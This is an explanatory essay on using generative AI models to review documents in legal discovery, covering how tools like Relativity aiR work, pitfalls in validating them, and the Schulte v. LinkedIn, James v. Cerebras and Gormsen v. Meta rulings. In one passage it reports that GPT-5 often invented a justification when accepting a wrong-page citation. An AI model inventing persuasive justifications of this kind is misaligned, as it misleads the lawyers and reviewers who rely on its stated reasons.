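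Using AI also changes when lawyers read the cases they cite. A lawyer who researches by hand has to open cases to find useful ones, and so reads at least part of them before writing. With AI, the lawyer gets a finished argument first, and reading the cases can seem like an optional last step just before a deadline.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because skipping the check costs more than doing it. Continuing sanctions show that many still do not. A brief with 30 citations and a 2% error rate would contain 0.6 false citations on average. At Oregon's rate of $500 per false citation, the expected fine is $300 even if the court catches every one. Many lawyers charge more than that for an hour of reading, so the paper's claim depends on heavier penalties, such as fee awards and suspension.

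## 2025 and 2026: generative AI as the document reviewer

A company with hundreds of thousands of emails to review needs a way to avoid reading most of them. In May 2026, LinkedIn told its opponents in a class action that a language model would make the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and that people would check samples. The opponents asked for error rates, among other things, but a federal magistrate judge in California denied the request. A week later, the parties to another case in the same district agreed to exchange error rates and the instructions they gave the model.

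### How a language model reviews documents

LinkedIn used Relativity aiR, a product of the review-software company Relativity. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes how it works, drawing on Relativity's own documentation. A review of this kind runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawyers write a prompt in ordinary language that explains the case and what counts as responsive. A pump maker's lawyers might tell the model to include any message about a failure of a certain seal, whatever the writer calls the part, and to leave out routine orders for spares.
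2. They try the prompt on a sample that people have already reviewed, look at the disagreements and revise the wording. Relativity recommends this step.
3. The software extracts the text of each document and sends it to the model with the prompt.
4. The model returns a recommendation, its reasons, and citations to the passages it relied on.
5. People check samples of the results.

*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that aiR also scores how relevant each document is and generates a "consideration", which is an argument against its own decision.

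Earlier forms of technology-assisted review (TAR) usually learned from documents that lawyers in the case had marked. A language model needs no training set from the case because it has already learned from an enormous amount of other text. It may recognize "the ring let go again" as a report of a seal failure without being shown an example. This is an advantage over keywords, which failed in Blair and Maron's study because people used so many names for the same thing.

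The prompt carries much the same risk as a seed set, because one mistake in it can affect every document. If the prompt gives the wrong end date, the model may reject a year of responsive email. The model also works from extracted text, so it may get nothing useful from a photograph or a badly scanned letter. Someone has to review those another way.

### What changes for validation

Generative AI review, like other review methods, divides documents into those marked responsive and those left out, so the sampling method from the *Broiler* order still works. But the sampling results can be misleading in ways that mattered less with older software.

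Lawyers can overstate recall by choosing the prompt that scores best on a test sample. Suppose the sample contains 100 responsive documents, and ten versions of a prompt all have a true recall of 75%. Some will score higher than others by luck. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would average about 82%, and a party that reported that score would overstate recall by about seven points. The real exaggeration would be smaller, because all ten versions are tested on the same documents and tend to fail on the same ones. Lawyers can avoid this problem by settling on a prompt before testing it on a fresh sample.

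A second run can also give different answers, because the model's output varies or its maker has updated it. Suppose two runs each find 8,000 of 10,000 responsive documents, with 7,600 in common. Recall is 80% both times, but the second run misses 400 documents that the first one found. A party that validates one run therefore needs to save that run's decisions and use them for the production, because the validation doesn't cover any other run.

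The elusion rate can be misleading if the model that reviewed the documents also checks the sample, which is the most tempting shortcut. If the model rejected every email that called the seal "the ring", it will probably reject those emails again when they turn up in the sample. The elusion rate would then look close to zero even if the review had missed many documents. A different model would be a better check, but it might miss the same documents.

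A person who reads the model's reasons before deciding is not a fully independent check. Verma found that GPT-5 often invented a justification when it accepted a citation to the wrong page, and a persuasive explanation like that could also mislead a document reviewer. The *Broiler* protocol dealt with a similar problem by hiding earlier decisions from the expert. In a generative review, the party would also have to hide the model's score, reasons and selected passages.

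### What is known about accuracy

Lea Malani Bays wrote in *Trial* magazine in May 2025 that early studies suggested generative AI could identify over 95% of the relevant documents in a collection and might outperform both human reviewers and TAR. Ahmadia and colleagues quote the passage in their article on validating AI review.

A recall of 95% needs explanation, because careful people do not agree with one another that often. Grossman and Cormack estimated that one good team's recall, measured against another good team's decisions, is at most about 70%. A model could exceed that by marking far more documents than the people who made the answer key did, which would lower its precision. Somebody could also have revised the prompt until the model's results matched that key. A high recall figure therefore means little unless readers also know the precision and whether the test documents were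 new to the people who wrote the prompt.

Grossman, Cormack and Jason Baron were more doubtful in 2024. *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* described TAR 1.0 and TAR 2.0 as the two most established methods. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so old test results, good or bad, are a poor guide to how they perform now.

Generative AI review still needs testing. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) argued that excitement about language models should not distract from whether an application works. It called for both general benchmarks and tests of the results in each case. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* (July 2026), the discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger contrasted the long record of research and case law on TAR with language models that decide responsiveness, for which she still saw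 "nothing like that consensus". Twigger heads a company that sells discovery software.

Repeating the TREC experiments would not be enough, because the Enron emails have been public for many years and a language model may have seen them during training, perhaps along with discussions of which ones mattered. A convincing test would use private documents and an answer key made by people who had not seen the model's output, and it would score a competing TAR review against the same key.

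Sellers' assurances are weaker evidence because sellers have an interest in giving them. After the LinkedIn ruling, Relativity wrote that such a workflow "holds up" when lawyers document it and disclose it in good faith. But a workflow can survive a motion in court and still miss relevant documents.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Todd Crowder, Kevin Schulte and Garrick Vance sued LinkedIn in January 2022, alleging that it had monopolized professional social networking and overcharged its Premium subscribers. The court docketed the case as *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, but the discovery order uses Schulte's name. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler signed the order on June 30, 2026, and the court entered it the next day.

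On May 15 LinkedIn had given the plaintiffs 25 search strings that it would run on the files of 19 employees, and disclosed that aiR would then filter out non-responsive documents. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn replied that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR was "being used to make final responsiveness calls", and that people would review samples from each category of responsiveness (quoted in Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

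Beeler refused the plaintiffs' requests to forbid the keyword filtering, to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of those 19 employees, and to order disclosure of figures about the review.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at length. The plaintiffs said the search strings "artificially" reduced the number of documents that aiR would see, but they had not argued that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. Beeler followed earlier rulings, including *Biomet*, that allowed keywords before TAR. She also considered the burden. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so the full set for all 19 would be several terabytes, and LinkedIn would have to pay to process, store and review it. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to come back if they could not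 agree.

This part of the ruling is partly persuasive, because a party that thinks a filter is too narrow can usually suggest a missing term. But the general objection has some force. A language model's main advantage is recognizing documents that do not use the expected words, and a keyword filter removes many of those before they reach the model. Nobody showed Beeler how many responsive documents the search strings would miss.

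The third demand covered elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's predictions. Beeler refused it for two reasons. First, an interim order on electronic discovery required a party only to disclose that it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents, and LinkedIn had disclosed that and more. Second, the demand was discovery on discovery, which requires evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents in the review, which was not enough.

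The plaintiffs were in a difficult position because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. Beeler ruled less than seven weeks after LinkedIn disclosed its method, so the plaintiffs may have had few produced documents to check for gaps. The usual complaint about burden is also weaker here, because LinkedIn was already sampling its results and could have reported them with little extra work. But one figure would probably have led to arguments about how LinkedIn had drawn and coded the samples, and the plaintiffs had never secured a right to that figure. *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), from Twigger's company Minerva26, notes that the parties negotiated the order in 2023 and did not try to amend it.

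Beeler let the use of generative AI for final responsiveness decisions continue, but she did not have to decide whether it was reasonable. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, written with his law-firm colleague Reema Holz, Peck (2026) calls the order the first federal decision to accept that use. He also acknowledges that the plaintiffs did not challenge it and the court did not question it, so the headline is too strong.

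She also had no accuracy figure for aiR. According to HaystackID's *"Search, Forward" with AI*, the plaintiffs had asked for error, recall and precision rates, but LinkedIn relied on the discovery order and declined to disclose more than it already had. The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether aiR found, for example, 90% of the relevant documents or 30%.

A requesting party that needs to find a specific gap may use AI to look for it, which carries its own risks. In *White v. Walmart* (2026), counsel forwarded an AI-generated list of discovery deficiencies without checking it. As with citations, someone has to check each alleged gap against the requests and the documents before sending the list.

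### James v. Cerebras

On July 7, 2026, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman entered a very different order in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. The plaintiffs are authors who allege that Cerebras, best known for its AI chips, trained its own language models on pirated books. The two sides had negotiated the order and asked Illman to approve it.

Twigger gives the fullest account. The order has separate rules for keywords, TAR and "AI responsiveness review", and a party that chooses the last must tell its opponent a great deal:

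- It must name each model and version and say where the model runs.
- It must explain how it selected the documents for the model, which types it excluded, and how it reviewed those instead.
- It must hand over all its prompts, and any later change within three business days.
- It must report how the model's scores were distributed and how often it adjusted the prompts or the model.
- It must check for hallucination, oversimplified summaries and misclassification, and have a person confirm every privilege decision.

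A party can hold back a genuinely proprietary prompt, but it has to list the prompt and let the opposing lawyers inspect it in confidence. Under another provision, a party that uses two methods in sequence, such as keywords and then AI, must disclose the plan in advance, compare the results with and without the extra filter, and let the opponent sample the excluded documents. A clause like that would have helped the plaintiffs in *Schulte*.

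Twigger's first reaction was that she would "never agree to any of this", because lawyers normally protect their prompts as work product (material they prepare for a lawsuit). eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* expressed the same surprise. Twigger's best explanation is the experience of Cerebras's law firm, which also represents OpenAI in its copyright cases. The parties in those cases fought over discovery at great expense, and OpenAI often had to disclose the information anyway, so agreeing in advance may have looked cheaper.

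The disclosures will be demanding because lawyers may revise a prompt many times in a week, and a hosted model can change without their doing anything. Twigger thinks a party would probably have to document every update. Without a record of the version, nobody can tell whether the model that passed the test also reviewed the documents.

To validate the review, the party must sample the documents that the AI rejected, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two points. That requires about 2,400 documents, as in *Da Silva Moore*. The party must also report prevalence, recall, precision and elusion. Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery* quotes the order as saying that elusion "shall not exceed 3%", while eDiscovery Today describes the figure as an expectation. According to Twigger, a higher rate in practice obliges the parties to confer and take corrective steps.

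### What a 3% ceiling leaves open

Twigger considers the 3% limit aggressive. Whether it is depends on how many responsive documents the review found. If the AI rejects 500,000 documents and 3% of them are responsive, the review has missed 15,000. Recall could still be almost anything:

| Responsive documents found | Responsive documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 15,000 | 95% |
| 45,000 | 15,000 | 75% |
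| 15,000 | 15,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 25% |

The ceiling in the first row is stricter than most courts would think necessary. A review that had found nearly all the responsive documents would require corrective steps if it missed one more. In the last row, a review that missed three-quarters of the responsive documents would still pass.

If fewer than 3% of the documents in the collection are responsive, a party could expect to pass without any review by rejecting documents at random. The rejected group would contain about the same share of responsive documents as the whole collection. Biomet, for example, estimated that only 1.37% to 2.47% of its whole collection was responsive.

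A fixed recall target leads to a different elusion limit in each case. To reach 75% recall after finding 5,000 responsive documents, the review could miss at most 1,667, or 0.33% of the 500,000. A sample of 2,400 would be too small to enforce that limit precisely. At a true rate of 0.33%, the sample would be expected to contain eight responsive documents. If the reviewers found exactly eight, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14% to 0.66%, which corresponds to recall between 60% and 87%. The two-point margin in the order is six times the rate reviewers would have to measure.

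An elusion sample can also miss a particular kind of document. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), which Ahmadia and colleagues cite, running one more search term on the null set raised doubts about the elusion test's reliability.

The *Cerebras* parties have some protection against these problems because they must also report recall. An opponent who saw recall of 25% would object. But the automatic duty to confer and correct depends on elusion, so that opponent would have to start a dispute over a review that had met the agreed limit. Basing that duty on recall, with a confidence interval, would have been better.

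For the same reason, an elusion estimate alone would have told the *Schulte* plaintiffs little about recall.

### Gormsen v. Meta

Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal had considered language models as reviewers six months before *Schulte*. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is suing Meta on behalf of an estimated 46.6 million British Facebook users, alleging that it required them to give up data about their activity elsewhere to use the site. The tribunal's *Ruling (Disclosure)* (2025), dated December 16, puts the provisional claim at about £3 billion. The document requests still in dispute filled 79 large pages.

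*The Use of AI in Disclosure*, Ellie Mills's article for the law firm Burges Salmon, summarizes the passages on AI. The tribunal called technology both "a curse and a cure" because it creates the mass of documents and may also help to search them. The tribunal was "not willing to be prescriptive" and left the choice of tools to the solicitor in charge of Meta's search. AI-intensive review did not seem generally inappropriate to the tribunal if people stringently tested and checked the work. The tribunal also did not regard AI as experimental when used to supplement human review.

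That is narrower than what LinkedIn did, because the tribunal had in mind a tool that assists human reviewers, while aiR made the final decisions and people checked samples. The tribunal also took seriously Meta's concern that language models might not handle the size and complexity of this case. The long list of requests gives that concern some weight, because a model may apply one clear definition of "responsive" better than dozens of overlapping ones.

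The tribunal went further than Beeler on proportionality. It recognized that AI may change which searches are reasonable by making review cheaper and faster, but noted that some documents do not suit AI and that the tools themselves require money and staff. Beeler did not rule out that argument, but on the record before her the cost of several terabytes was too high. If review keeps getting cheaper, requesting parties will have a better case for larger searches, though they will need evidence of storage and processing costs as well as the price of the model.

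The tribunal's approach to disclosure is also less favorable to the producing party. Under principles it quoted from an earlier case, that party must specify what search it did and why further search would be unreasonable. Meta's reviewers had written instructions, and the closest equivalent in a generative review is the prompt. The tribunal did not order Meta to reveal the instructions, but told it to be ready to do so later.

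### Is generative AI a form of TAR?

Beeler described aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review". This label worked against the plaintiffs because the clause on TAR gave them no right to error rates. It also helped them, because that clause would not have required LinkedIn to disclose its use of aiR if aiR had not been TAR. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), whatever a protocol requires for TAR will probably apply to generative AI too.

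The Sedona Conference's definition of TAR does not quite fit LinkedIn's review, because it describes software that extends experts' judgments on a smaller set of documents to the rest, and LinkedIn used no such set. But Grossman and Cormack counted H5's work as TAR in their 2011 comparison, even though H5 had written search rules instead of training a classifier. A prompt is more like those rules than like a seed set. Ahmadia and colleagues call generative AI "TAR With a New Classification Engine", although one of them, Cristin Traylor, works for Relativity and so has an interest in the comparison.

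Beeler treated generative AI as TAR, while Illman's order gives it separate rules. Minerva26 sees a conflict between the two, but it is smaller than it looks, because Beeler was interpreting a 2023 clause that mentioned only TAR and Illman was approving what two parties had chosen. Even the *Cerebras* order does not fully separate AI review from TAR, because its definition of AI review includes deep-learning classifiers and similarity analysis, which a lawyer could also use in TAR.

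Treating generative AI as TAR makes sense when deciding whether a party may use it. Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry and does not specify a technology. Courts have also accepted machine decisions that no person reviewed. TAR has long excluded documents based on a score, and in *Dynamo Holdings* a program's scores determined what the IRS received.

The comparison works less well for disclosure. Two days after Beeler signed her order, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the TAR training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive. Berman and colleagues explain that the sample would show how Uber had trained the software. A generative review may have no training documents to sample. The nearest equivalents are the prompt and the documents lawyers used to refine it, but it is still unsettled whether courts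 will order a party to reveal its prompts. If judges order only the disclosures they ordered for TAR, a requesting party could learn less about how a language model was instructed than it would have learned about how a classifier was trained.

The label also doesn't show whether the review is accurate. When Peck approved TAR in 2012, he at least had two published comparisons with human review. Those results apply only to the systems tested, so they cannot show how well a particular prompt and model will do on LinkedIn's email.

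The *Broiler* order applied nearly the same blind test of 3,000 documents to TAR and manual review, so it mattered little which label a review method carried. A party could use that test for a generative AI review too, with a few additions. It would settle the prompt and model version before drawing the sample, keep the decisions it tested, and have people code the documents without seeing the model's answers.
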